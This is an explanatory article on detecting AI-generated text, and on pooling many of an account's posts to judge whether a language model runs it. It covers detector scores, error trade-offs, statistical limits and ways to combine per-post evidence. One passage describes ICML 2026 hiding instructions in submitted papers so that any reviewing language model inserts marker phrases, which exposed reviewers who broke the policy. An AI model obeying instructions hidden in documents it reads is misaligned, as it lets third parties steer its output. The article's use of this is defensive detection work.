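# Detecting an AI text generator from many of its outputs

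## What is being detected, a text or its source?

Detecting machine-generated text means working out whether a person or a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, wrote a text. Teachers want to know this about essays, shops about product reviews, and social media platforms about accounts that pose as people. Most detection methods classify one text at a time. But a platform that suspects an account usually has the account's whole post history, and those posts share a source, which may be a person, a language model, or an account that mixes the two. Pooling means using several texts from one source to classify that source.

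A moderator reviewing an account with 100 posts, each a sentence or two long, could ask whether a machine wrote a particular post, whether a machine runs the account, or which model runs it. The answer to one of these questions can be poor evidence about the others.

### Three questions about one account

Researchers have mostly worked on deciding whether a human or a machine wrote a single post. In *SPADE*, Jiang, Schwab and Li (2026) distinguish this task from identifying which model wrote a text, and describe the first as the predominant way to frame detection.

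Knowing whether a machine wrote one post is not enough to tell whether a person or software runs the account. Someone who lets a chatbot tidy one reply in twenty has published machine-written posts but still runs the account. *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2019) describes coordinated social bots (accounts that software controls wholly or in part) that post human-written content, so even a perfect text detector would clear every post. One of the paper's simplest examples is a Twitter account that imitates Big Ben by posting every hour, which takes no language model. The wording of posts helps show whether software runs an account only when the operator, the person or group behind the account, has a language model write them.

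Some accounts are neither clearly human nor clearly bots. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, calls bot-assisted humans and human-assisted bots "cyborgs" and doubts that either label can describe them adequately. The survey *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024) likewise treats text that a person and a model wrote together as a separate problem, harder than deciding whether a text is human or machine-written.

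Identifying which model wrote a text is called attribution. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose among five model families, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. It was right 99.7% of the time on subject areas and model versions included in its training data, and 74.3% when neither was included. The texts were roughly 90 to 220 words long, far longer than a typical post. Models from the same family are harder to tell apart. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) reached 81% among eight families, against 12.5% for guessing, but only 61% to 72% on pairs of Llama models, against 50% for guessing. Attribution matters more to someone who wants to trace a text to a provider than to a moderator, who can act against an account without knowing the model.

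### How a model writes and how a detector scores

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these numbers into probabilities. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection*). The best-known setting for adjusting the draw is temperature, T. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) defines it as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. A low T favours the most likely tokens, and as T approaches zero the model picks the most likely token every time.

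A detector assigns a text one number, the detector score, which is higher when the text looks more machine-written. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector classifies the text as machine-written. Three common kinds of detector differ in how they compute this score.

Some detectors run the text through a language model of their own, the scoring model, and record how probable each token is. This method assumes that human writing is less probable under such a model than machine writing is. It is called "zero-shot" or "training-free" because it needs no labelled examples. Binoculars, a widely used detector of this kind, compares how improbable the text is under one model with how improbable one model's predictions are under another.

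To build a trained classifier, developers collect and label human-written and AI-generated texts, then fit a model to tell them apart. They often start from an existing language model such as RoBERTa and fine-tune it for the task. These classifiers tend to do very well on text like their training data and noticeably worse on other text.

**A watermark** is a signal that the provider of a language model plants in text during generation. In the first scheme that Ghosal and colleagues describe, a secret rule splits the vocabulary at each step into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model picks green tokens more often than it otherwise would. If the green list holds a share γ of the vocabulary, a writer who does not know the rule will use about γN green tokens in a text of N tokens. The detector counts the green tokens, G, and computes z = (G − γN) / √(Nγ(1 − γ)), which is how far G is from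 γN in standard deviations. Ko and colleagues point out that this works only if the provider chose to embed the watermark.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a detector gives five human posts the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and five machine posts the scores 0.35, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.55, it flags one of the human posts and three of the machine posts, so the false positive rate is 20% and the true positive rate is 60%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the false positive rate to 0% and the true positive rate to 40%. Every detector has this trade-off, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

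AUROC (some papers write AUC) measures the ranking without fixing a threshold, as the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one. In the example, the machine post scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC is 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score human texts higher than machine texts. Dubois and colleagues lowered AUROC from 0.99 to 0.01 in some cases by changing only the settings for drawing tokens.

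A detector with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at the strict thresholds needed for accusations. On RAID, a large public benchmark, Jiang and colleagues found that ImBD, a trained detector, had a higher average AUROC than Binoculars (0.875 against 0.719). But at a false positive rate of 5%, ImBD caught 22.8% of machine-generated texts, while Binoculars caught 37.1%.

The false positive rate also depends on the source of the human writing. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, set a threshold to give 5% false positives on a mixture of encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews. That threshold flagged 13.2% of the human-written Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of the news at a length of 50 tokens, using a simple probability score.

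A detector with a 5% false positive rate per post will wrongly flag about five posts from a human account with 100 posts. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one flag would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. A moderator who bans accounts over a single flagged post would therefore ban almost everyone with a long posting history.

### Why short posts are hard

In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) measured how length affects detection in social media text. They collected 73,521 real messages by 6,326 users of Reddit and Telegram, in 17 languages. Two language models then wrote replies that each user might have posted at the same points in the threads, at about the same length. In half of the conditions, the models also saw the user's earlier conversations. The real messages averaged 156 characters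 and the imitations 136. The AUROC for judging one message at a time, by length in characters, was as follows:

| Detector | Under 50 | 50 to 150 | Over 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.615 | 0.671 | 0.780 |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on other social media text | 0.632 | 0.686 | 0.786 |
| RoBERTa classifier trained on this dataset | 0.920 | 0.976 | 0.990 |

Every row improves with length, but the gap between the two RoBERTa rows is bigger than any length effect. The two classifiers share a base model and differ mainly in their training data. The stronger one was trained on this style of imitation by the same two generating models. When the researchers tested it on posts from real Twitter accounts that had accidentally revealed they were AI-driven, its AUROC per post fell from 0.969 to 0.714. The Binoculars row may somewhat understate the method's performance. To cover 17 languages,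 the researchers replaced its usual scoring models with a pair from the Qwen family, and Jiang and colleagues found that Binoculars did much worse with a different Qwen model than with Llama or Falcon.

Averaging explains much of the length effect. Many detector scores are an average over tokens, and an average over few tokens is noisy: its spread shrinks only with the square root of their number. Janga and Zhan worked out what this does to a fixed threshold. Let the threshold give a false positive rate α on texts of n₀ tokens, and let z be the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. On texts of n tokens the rate becomes

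1 − Φ(z√(n/n₀)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A threshold with 1% false positives at full length gives 5% at half that length and 12% at a quarter. For a Binoculars threshold set to 5% at 200 tokens, the formula predicts 36% at 10 tokens, and the measured figure was 29%.

The formula assumes that the average human score stays the same as texts get shorter. This holds for Binoculars, but with the plain log-likelihood score (the average log-probability per token), the human average drops sharply because the scoring model has little context for the first few words. As a result, the long-text threshold flags only 1% of 10-token human texts, but it also catches hardly any machine texts of that length.

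Setting a separate threshold for each length corrects the false positive rate, but short texts still provide too little evidence. With thresholds aimed at 5% false positives, Binoculars caught 10.5% of machine texts at 10 tokens, 21.6% at 50 and 59.1% at 200. Janga and Zhan also derive the length a detector needs for a given true positive rate. It grows with the inverse square of the gap between the average human and machine scores per token, so halving the gap quadruples the required length. For the log-likelihood score, which they computed with GPT-2, an old and small model, they estimate that catching 80% of machine texts takes about 1,100 tokens. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates well beyond the 200 tokens they tested, but a 140-character English post is far shorter, at perhaps 35 tokens.

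Better detectors can work with shorter texts. In tests by Jiang and colleagues on texts cut to 75 tokens, their trained detector reached an AUROC of 0.982, against 0.787 for Binoculars. They attribute the difference to training, which teaches their detector to widen the gap between human and machine text, while a probability score not tuned for detection needs more text to become reliable. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) reports AUROC between 0.84 and 0.87 for three trained detectors on 25 characters, rising to 0.997 or more at 400. The test conditions were favorable, since the texts came from a single academic subject area and the detectors were retrained for each length.

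*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on passages that, according to Chicago Booth, ranged from about 1,000 words to fewer than 50. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests study reveals* reports that the best commercial detector kept its error rates on short texts mostly below 1%, while the other two performed poorly on very short samples. The prompts in that test asked for something similar to an original passage but didn't tell the models to sound like a particular person. This matters because, in the Reddit and Telegram data, giving the model a user's earlier conversations lowered the best classifier's AUROC from 0.986 to 0.953.

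A moderator who does not know the model, the prompt or the writer should expect only weak evidence from a short post, but evidence from many posts can add up. In one test on 10-token texts, Binoculars flagged 10.5% of machine texts and 5.9% of human ones. A single flag at those rates means very little. Over 100 such posts, however, a machine account would average about eleven flags and a human account about six.

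### Two research traditions

Methods for judging whole accounts predate the language models that now write their posts. Cresci dates the first work aimed specifically at automated accounts on social networks to January 2010. Early systems classified each account separately as a bot or a legitimate user. Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University, computes over 1,000 features of a Twitter account, covering its profile, its contacts, and the timing, content and sentiment of its posts. Yang and colleagues note that most techniques judged accounts by processing many posts, and cite a 2018 method for judging a single tweet as a recent development. From about 2012, other teams analyzed groups of accounts together, looking for coordination that can't be seen in any one account.

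Research on detecting generated text has centered on single documents. Ghosal and colleagues define the task as deciding whether "a candidate passage" is AI-generated or human-written, and most benchmarks consist of standalone essays, news stories and reviews. Bot researchers relied instead on metadata and network structure, and made only basic use of the wording. Trokhymovych and colleagues observe that platforms now restrict access to the account data these systems used, while language models produce posts that defeat the older content features. They combine the two approaches by scoring every message with a text detector and averaging the scores for each user. These averages separated bots from people better than the individual scores separated bot posts from human ones.

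## Why can many texts reveal what one text cannot?

Two teams at the University of Maryland published results on detecting machine-generated text that seem to conflict but are compatible, because they concern different amounts of evidence. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved a limit on the performance of any detector and argued that the limit would tighten as language models learned to write more like people. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, responded that this limit is too pessimistic when a detector can examine many texts from one source, because enough texts make detection possible unless human and machine writing are identical. Both results follow from the same few steps of statistics.

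### The best possible test on one text

Imagine a platform where accounts post only three messages, with these probabilities:

| Post | Human | Machine | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lol" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| "Great point!" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| "I agree" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |

The total variation distance (TV) between two distributions is the largest possible difference between an event's probabilities under the two. Here the difference is largest for the post "Great point!", which has probability 0.4 under the machine distribution and 0.2 under the human one, so TV is 0.2. TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no text in common.

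A detector that sees one post flags some messages and clears the others. Drawing a flagged message is an event, so the true positive rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV. The false positive rate and the share of machine posts missed therefore add up to at least 1 − TV, a result known as Le Cam's lemma. In the example, a detector that flags only "Great point!" has a false positive rate of 20% and misses 60% of machine posts. The total is 80%, or 1 − 0.2, so no other rule has a lower total.

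Flagging a message x adds its machine probability m(x) to the true positive rate and its human probability h(x) to the false positive rate, so flagging helps when the likelihood ratio m(x)/h(x) is greater than 1. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, for any false positive rate a moderator is willing to accept, the most sensitive test flags the messages whose likelihood ratio is above some threshold.

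If human and machine texts are equally common, the best possible test misclassifies a single text with probability ½(1 − TV). In the example, that is 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) explains that no classifier can do better, because the text doesn't contain the information it would need.

### A ceiling on AUROC

Sadasivan and colleagues turned this limit into a bound on AUROC. AUROC also equals the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. At every point the true positive rate is at most the false positive rate plus TV, and it can't exceed 1. The area that this puts out of reach is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV, so

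AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. An AUROC of 0.9 requires a TV of at least 0.55. A detector used to support accusations needs few false positives, and catching 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging only 1% of human texts requires a TV of at least 0.89.

The best detector often has an AUROC below this ceiling. Chakraborty and colleagues write that a likelihood-ratio test reaches the ceiling for any two distributions, but the test is certain to reach the minimum total error at only one threshold, and AUROC depends on all thresholds. In the three-message example, the ceiling is 0.68 and the likelihood-ratio test has an AUROC of 0.63. In general, the best AUROC lies between 1/2 + TV/2 and the ceiling.

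The pessimistic part of the argument is the empirical claim that better models lower TV. To test it, Sadasivan and colleagues compared web text with the output of GPT-2 models of four sizes. Nobody can estimate a probability for every possible text, so they sorted the tokens into five groups and compared sequences of group labels. The estimated TV fell as the models grew. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) takes the argument further, calling detection a transient phenomenon that works only until models approximate human writing closely enough.

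GPT-2 is weak evidence for this forecast. OpenAI trained it only to predict web text, while developers train current chatbots further to give useful answers, which is a different goal from writing like the average person. Chakraborty and colleagues similarly argue that a writing assistant for people with moderate English skills should write differently from them, which makes it easier to detect. But if the forecast is right and TV keeps falling, the ceiling for a single text approaches 0.5.

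### What more texts add

Suppose the source draws each post independently from the same distribution (i.i.d.). The probability of a set of posts is then the product of the individual probabilities, so the set's likelihood ratio is the product of the individual ratios. Two posts of "Great point!" have a ratio of 2 × 2 = 4, while one "Great point!" and one "lol" have a ratio of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The distance between human and machine rises from 0.2 for single posts to 0.28 for pairs.

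Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each "Great point!" adds 0.69 to the total, each "lol" subtracts 0.51, and "I agree" changes nothing. A human post contributes −0.12 on average and a machine post +0.12. After 100 posts, the totals for human accounts average about −11.7 with a standard deviation of 4.6, and those for machine accounts average about +12.4 with a standard deviation of 5.1. A threshold at zero misclassifies about 1% of either kind, whereas the best test on one post had a 40% error rate. The gap between the averages grows in proportion to the number of posts, n, while the spread grows only with √n.

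A short calculation shows how fast the overlap disappears. For one text, the overlap 1 − TV equals the sum, over all possible texts, of the smaller of m(x) and h(x). The smaller of two numbers is never larger than m(x)^α h(x)^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. Over n independent texts, the sum of these terms becomes an n-th power:

1 − TVₙ ≤ (Σ m(x)^α h(x)^(1−α))ⁿ,

where TVₙ is the distance between n texts from the machine and n texts from the human. Choose the α that makes the sum smallest. Minus the logarithm of that smallest sum is the **Chernoff information**, C, and the overlap is at most e^(−nC). Chakraborty and colleagues cite the matching result from large-deviation theory, that the overlap shrinks at this exponential rate and no faster. In the three-message example C is about 0.03, so after 100 posts the overlap is below 5%.

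C is positive whenever the two distributions differ, so TVₙ approaches 1 as n grows. The upper bound on AUROC from Sadasivan and colleagues therefore rises to 1. The best achievable AUROC also approaches 1, because it is at least 1/2 + TVₙ/2.

Chakraborty and colleagues also calculate how many texts are enough. Take the event on which the human and machine probabilities differ by TV, and count how many of the n texts fall in it. If a human text does so with probability p, a machine text does so with probability p + TV. Put the threshold halfway between the two expected counts. A standard bound on how far a count strays from its average shows that each error rate is at most exp(−n·TV²/2). For a target AUROC of A, it is therefore enough to have

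n ≥ (2/TV²) · ln(1/(1 − A)).

At a total variation distance (TV) of 0.1, a detector needs at most 600 posts to reach an AUROC of 0.95. The paper's formula, (1/TV²) · ln(2/(1 − A)), gives about 370, because the proof assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling. Correcting this assumption never doubles the number, so the conclusion still holds. In both versions, halving the TV quadruples the number of texts needed. Ghosal and colleagues call this growth exponential, which makes a good imitator sound harder to detect than it is.

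### A worked example with weak scores

Moderators don't have the true likelihood ratio, but they can average the scores of an ordinary detector. Suppose these scores are normally distributed with the same spread for human and machine posts, and that the AUROC for one post is 0.60, a little below Binoculars' AUROC on social media messages under 50 characters. The average machine score is then only 0.36 standard deviations above the average human score.

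Averaging n independent posts leaves this gap unchanged and divides the spread by √n. The AUROC for the account becomes Φ(0.253√n), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ(0.253) = 0.60.

| Posts per account | AUROC | Machine accounts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 58% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 90% |
| 200 | above 0.999 | 99.7% |

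The last column matters more to a moderator. With 20 posts the AUROC is fairly high, at 0.87, but a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human accounts still misses three in four machine accounts. Catching 90% of machine accounts takes about 101 posts if one human account in 100 may be wrongly flagged. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 less than doubles the number of posts needed, to about 195.

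A better score would need fewer posts. *Who Wrote This?* points out that the exact log-likelihood ratio keeps all the information needed for the best decision, while a cruder score can lose some separation but never add any. The table relies heavily on the posts being independent, but a real person's posts resemble one another, so it shows what pooling achieves in the ideal case.

### Why the same distance can require 230 posts or 13,500

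Two kinds of machine account can each have a total variation distance (TV) of 0.01 from human accounts, yet a test may need a different number of posts to detect each kind.

In 1% of its posts, the first kind leaves a marker that never occurs in human posts, so one marker shows that an account isn't human. The chance of seeing at least one in 300 posts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95%, so a moderator who bans on the first marker catches 95% of these accounts and never bans a human. About 230 posts are enough for an AUROC of 0.95.

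The other kind has a common habit, such as ending a post without a full stop, slightly more often than people do, in 51% of posts instead of 50%. Each time the habit appears, the likelihood ratio is only 1.02. Chance variation hides a difference of one post in 100 until there are many posts, and reaching an AUROC of 0.95 takes about 13,500.

The formula from the previous section gives 60,000 posts for both. Chakraborty and colleagues state their theorem with the symbol Ω, which means that at least on the order of this many posts are required. Their proof instead shows that this many are enough. The marker example contradicts the theorem as stated, since 230 posts are enough there.

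The Hellinger divergence predicts the difference much better. It is defined as

H² = 1 − Σ √(m(x)h(x)),

and it suits pooling because the sum of square roots, like the sum in the Chernoff calculation, turns into an n-th power over n independent texts. H² is about 0.005 for the marker and 0.00005 for the habit. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, recount the known rule: when both sources are equally common, reaching an error rate δ takes on the order of log(1/δ)/H² samples. The rule predicts that the habit needs 100 times as many posts as the marker. The actual ratio at an AUROC of 0.95 is about 60, which is reasonable for a rule that holds only up to a constant factor.

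H² always lies between TV²/2 and TV. As TV shrinks, the number of posts needed for detection can therefore grow as slowly as 1/TV, when the machine does something people never do, or as fast as 1/TV², when it does ordinary things at slightly different rates. Designers of whole-account detectors should look for features that are very rare in human writing, even if most machine posts lack them and they would therefore do badly on a benchmark of single texts.

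Pensia and colleagues also studied the case where one source is much rarer than the other, as bots usually are. One of their examples has the same structure as the marker. If only a small share of accounts are machines, calling every account human is wrong only for that share, so a useful test must make fewer errors, say a tenth as many. With the marker, this takes roughly the same number of posts however rare the machines are, because there are no false positives to outnumber the true ones. If humans were the rare group, the test would need more posts as they became rarer, because it would have to distinguish the few humans, who never show the marker, from the many machines that haven't shown it yet.

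Real markers sometimes appear in human posts too. For example, machine accounts post chatbot refusal messages by accident, but people also quote them as jokes. If 0.1% of human posts contain such a message, banning every account with at least one in 300 posts would ban 26% of human accounts. Requiring at least two lowers this to 4% and still catches 80% of the machines.

### What the experiments tested

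Experiments could show whether real detectors gain as much from extra texts as the theorem allows. Chakraborty and colleagues ran several, mostly with news articles from the XSum dataset and Wikipedia paragraphs from the Squad dataset. They gave language models the first 50 tokens of each human text and had the models write the rest.

Only one of these experiments clearly gave the detector more independent texts. The researchers trained a simple classifier on word counts, first with single texts and then with pairs from the same kind of source. AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97.

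The improvement with pairs is larger than a second text alone can explain. With normally distributed scores, a second independent text would raise an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81. Even the most favourable distributions would not explain the result. If 0.73 were the best possible AUROC on one text, TV could be at most 0.46, the TV for pairs could be at most 1 − (1 − 0.46)² = 0.71, and the AUROC for pairs could be at most 0.96. The classifier for pairs must therefore have had some other advantage over the one for single texts. One plausible advantage is more training data, since 500 passages can form up to 124,750 pairs. If a passage appeared in both training and test pairs, the classifier could also have learned to recognize it. The experiment supports the claim that pairs are easier to classify, but its results are not a reliable measure of how much pooling helps.

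Another result, a rise in AUROC from 58% to 97%, was calculated without running a detector. The researchers estimated the distance between human and GPT-2 text from the frequencies of word sequences, then converted each distance into the AUROC of an ideal detector. The distance rose from about 0.08 for single words to about 0.76 for six-word sequences. The result therefore shows the effect of using longer pieces of text, rather than more texts.

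The estimate is also unreliable, because most long sequences are too rare for a sample to measure their frequencies accurately. Suppose two groups of people choose among the same million equally likely phrases, and we collect 1,000 phrases from each group. The two collections will share about one phrase. Treating the observed frequencies as the true probabilities gives a distance of about 0.999, although the real distance is zero. Comparing two sets of human passages in the same way would show how much of the rise from 58% to 97% reflects a real difference. Sadasivan and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tokens into five groups, but their method misses any difference within a group.

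Most of the remaining evidence also concerns length. When the researchers gave longer passages to two RoBERTa classifiers from OpenAI and to ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, AUROC rose from around 50% to 90%. Two further datasets involved fake news and film reviews rather than comparisons of humans with machines. The film review task was to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The estimated ceiling for a single word was 0.585, while ordinary classifiers given whole reviews scored above 0.8.

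*Position*, the version that Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024, offers guidelines on how much text detection needs "either through sample size or sequence length". More texts and longer texts are not interchangeable. Suppose that a machine imitates a person perfectly in half of its texts and writes in an obvious machine style in the other half. If the only evidence is one text, the best test's error never falls below 25%, however long the text is, because half of the machine texts look human throughout. With ten separate texts, the chance that all ten are perfect imitations is one in 1,024. *Who Wrote This?* likewise cautions that although a longer text may contain more evidence, the basic error formula doesn't guarantee that the error approaches zero.

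### What the theorem leaves open

In a later version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues object that Chakraborty and colleagues' theorem assumes independent samples, while sentences in a document are often correlated. They add that many samples may not be available. For example, a teacher can't practically ask a student for several essays on one assignment, and a Twitter bot may not publish longer tweets written entirely by AI.

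The objection about essays is sound. Ghosal and colleagues also distinguish bots, which produce plenty of text, from a single student essay, where the limit for one text applies in full. Institutions can sometimes collect several samples per student, as *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) suggests, which may reduce the overlap between human and AI writing. The objection about Twitter is weaker, since posts can be short if there are many of them. The objections about human editing and correlated posts are harder to dismiss. Chakraborty and colleagues have a second theorem that covers dependent texts, but it requires more of them.

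A larger practical problem is that nobody knows the two distributions. The likelihood-ratio test needs the probability of each post under both, and the probability of a machine post depends on the model, its settings and a prompt that the operator keeps private. Even with access to the model, estimating these probabilities can take many samples. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) considers a tester who must estimate each next-token probability by repeatedly sampling from the model. The number of samples needed per token grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, but with the inverse square of the allowed estimation error.

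The distribution of human text is harder to estimate because there is no model to sample from. *Robust hypothesis testing and distribution estimation in Hellinger distance* (2020) describes a test that tolerates small deviations from the assumed distributions and needs only a constant factor more samples than the best test. But the deviations have to be small compared with the difference between human and machine. For example, if a habit appears in 50% of human posts and 51% of machine posts, a person who happens to have it in 51% of posts looks the same as the machine on this feature, and collecting more posts only increases confidence in the wrong verdict.

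A test may also be able to separate two sources in principle but take too much computing time to run. Language models choose their tokens with pseudorandom numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Other researchers therefore argued that a model can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. A person is very unlikely to write one of those texts by chance, so the true total variation distance (TV) is close to 1. Sadasivan and colleagues accept this but reply that a detector without the seed can't exploit this difference in any feasible amount of computing time, so it finds the pseudorandom model practically as hard to detect as a truly random one.

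If the human and machine distributions are identical, every text has a likelihood ratio of 1, and so does every collection of texts. The Chernoff information is then zero, and collecting more posts doesn't help. Chakraborty and colleagues consider an exact match unlikely because human writing is so diverse. But Sadasivan and colleagues point out that the human distribution in their theorem can be that of one person or group. A model trained to write like one person only has to match that person's posts, not all human writing.

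## How are scores for single texts combined into one verdict?

A moderator who has run a detector over an account's posts has one score per post and needs one decision about the account. If the posts were independent and the moderator knew the probability of each text under both sources, the sum of log likelihood ratios would be the best basis for that decision. Without those probabilities, the moderator can apply the same sum to the scores:

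L = Σ log(m(sᵢ)/h(sᵢ)).

Here sᵢ is the score of post i, and m and h are the probability densities of scores among machine posts and human posts. The moderator can estimate both densities by running the detector on posts of known origin. Most platforms and researchers use simpler rules, and how well each works depends on how the evidence is spread across the posts.

### The mean and the count

Suppose scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ for both kinds of post, around an average of μ_H for humans and μ_M for machines. Each term of the sum is then

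((μ_M − μ_H)/σ²) · (sᵢ − (μ_M + μ_H)/2),

so for a given number of posts L depends only on their mean score, and a threshold on the mean works as well as the full sum. Trokhymovych and colleagues classified users this way. If machine scores have a different spread from human scores, squared scores enter the sum as well. The standard deviation of an account's scores then becomes evidence too.

Some detectors give only a label, and then the moderator can count flagged posts. Take a detector that flags 10% of human posts and 30% of machine posts. Each flag adds log(0.3/0.1) = 1.10 to L, and each unflagged post subtracts 0.25, so the count contains all the evidence in the labels. If the detector flags a share q of a source's posts, the chance of at least k flags in n posts is

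Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j posts out of n. With 20 posts and a cut-off of 5 flags, the rule wrongly flags about 4% of human accounts and catches 76% of machine accounts. With 100 posts and a cut-off of 20, the figures are about 0.2% and 99%. Both results assume independent posts. If a person's posts tend to trigger the detector together, more human accounts will reach the cut-off.

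*Who Said That?* (2023) uses a counting rule to build a benchmark from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. If Zhihu labelled more than three of a user's first ten answers as suspected AI writing, the researchers treated the user as an AI and all their answers as AI-generated. With the example detector, this rule would wrongly flag 1.3% of humans and catch 35% of machines. It also mislabels mixed accounts, because if a person used a chatbot for four answers, the rule would mark all their answers as machine-written.

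Reducing each score to a label discards evidence. If the scores behind the 10% and 30% figures are normally distributed with equal spread, the mean score of 20 posts catches 95% of machine accounts, while a count of the labels catches 76% at the same false positive rate. The mean needs only about 10 posts to catch 76%. However, a single extreme score can distort the mean but adds only one to the count.

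### Why one flagged post is not enough

The strictest counting rule condemns an account if any of its posts is flagged. This rule fails even when the detector's false positive rate is far below the 5% in the earlier example. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Online Detection of LLM-Generated Texts via Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, give the rule's false positive rate after T texts as 1 − δᵀ, where δ is the detector's accuracy on human texts. At 99% accuracy, an account with 100 human-written posts has a 63% chance of being wrongly condemned.

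Commercial detectors have this problem too. Jabarian and Imas measured false positive rates between 0.5% and 2.4% for three of them on short product and restaurant reviews. If one flagged text is enough to flag an account, detectors with those rates would wrongly flag between 39% and 91% of human accounts with 100 independent texts each. To keep that share to 1%, a detector could wrongly flag only one human text in 10,000.

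In 2026 the machine learning conference ICML used a method with a far lower error rate than that. Its organizers hid instructions in each submitted paper that told any language model reading it to include two phrases, drawn at random from a list of 170,000, in its review. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review from reviewers under that policy at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged review. ICML therefore rejected a paper if its designated reviewer had written even one flagged review. It removed reviewers from the pool only if more than half of their reviews were flagged, which applied to 51 people.

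### Faint evidence everywhere or strong evidence in a few posts

Several rules start by converting each score into a p-value, the share of human posts that score at least as high. The conversion puts scores from different detectors, or from posts of different lengths, on one scale. Human posts have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while machine posts have more values near 0.

**Fisher's method** adds the logarithms of the p-values:

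F = −2 Σ log pᵢ.

For n independent human posts, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. Suppose an account has 20 posts, each with a p-value of 0.2. No single post is suspicious, but F is 64.4, which fewer than 1% of human accounts would reach.

*Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (Heard and Rubin-Delanchy, 2017) shows when each method is most powerful by rewriting the methods as likelihood-ratio tests. Fisher's method is most powerful when the density of machine p-values is proportional to p^(a−1), with a between 0 and 1, so that it rises steeply near zero. Stouffer's method converts each p-value back into a normal score and adds those scores. It is most powerful when the underlying scores are normal with equal spread, and in that case it gives the same verdicts as the mean score.

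Another rule uses only the highest score, or equivalently the smallest p-value. For a false positive rate of α per account, the threshold must be high enough that a single human post stays below it with probability (1 − α)^(1/n). Heard and Rubin-Delanchy find this rule very hard to justify, because they can prove it optimal only under an odd assumption about how the other p-values depend on the smallest one. But the following calculation shows that a rule can be useful without being exactly optimal.

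The table gives the share of machine accounts that each rule catches using 20 posts per account, at a false positive rate of 4.3%. In the "faint" column, every machine post scores on average 0.76 standard deviations above the human mean, the same shift that produced the earlier flag rates of 10% and 30%. In the "concentrated" column, one post scores on average 5 standard deviations above the human mean, and the other 19 score like human posts.

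| Rule | Faint | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 95% | 28% |
| Fisher's method | 92% | 82% |
| At least 5 flags | 76% | 11% |
| Highest score | 31% | 98% |

The mean and the highest score each do best in one column and badly in the other. Fisher's method is a reasonable choice for a moderator who doesn't know which kind of account to expect. But it is weaker when the evidence is concentrated, and *On p-value combination of independent and frequent signals* (2022) notes that its power can be poor if only some of the p-values carry a signal.

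**Higher criticism** is a method for finding a few strong signals among many uninformative ones. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and call the j-th one p₍ⱼ₎. Then compute

HC = max √n · (j/n − p₍ⱼ₎) / √((j/n)(1 − j/n)),

where j runs over the smallest p-values, for example the lowest quarter. In a human account, p₍ⱼ₎ should be close to j/n. Higher criticism measures the surplus of small p-values at every possible cut-off and keeps the largest result, so it amounts to a counting rule whose threshold comes from the data. If 10 of 100 posts have p-values of 0.01 or less, where chance would produce about one, HC is at least 3.0.

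Kipnis (2019) applied the method to words instead of posts in *Higher Criticism for Discriminating Word-Frequency Tables and Authorship Attribution*. A binomial test compares each word's frequency in two texts and gives a p-value, and higher criticism combines the p-values for all the words. This suits authorship problems, where perhaps a few words out of thousands differ and no single word is decisive. The words that contributed most had stable frequencies across one author's documents, which suggests that the method detected style more than topic.

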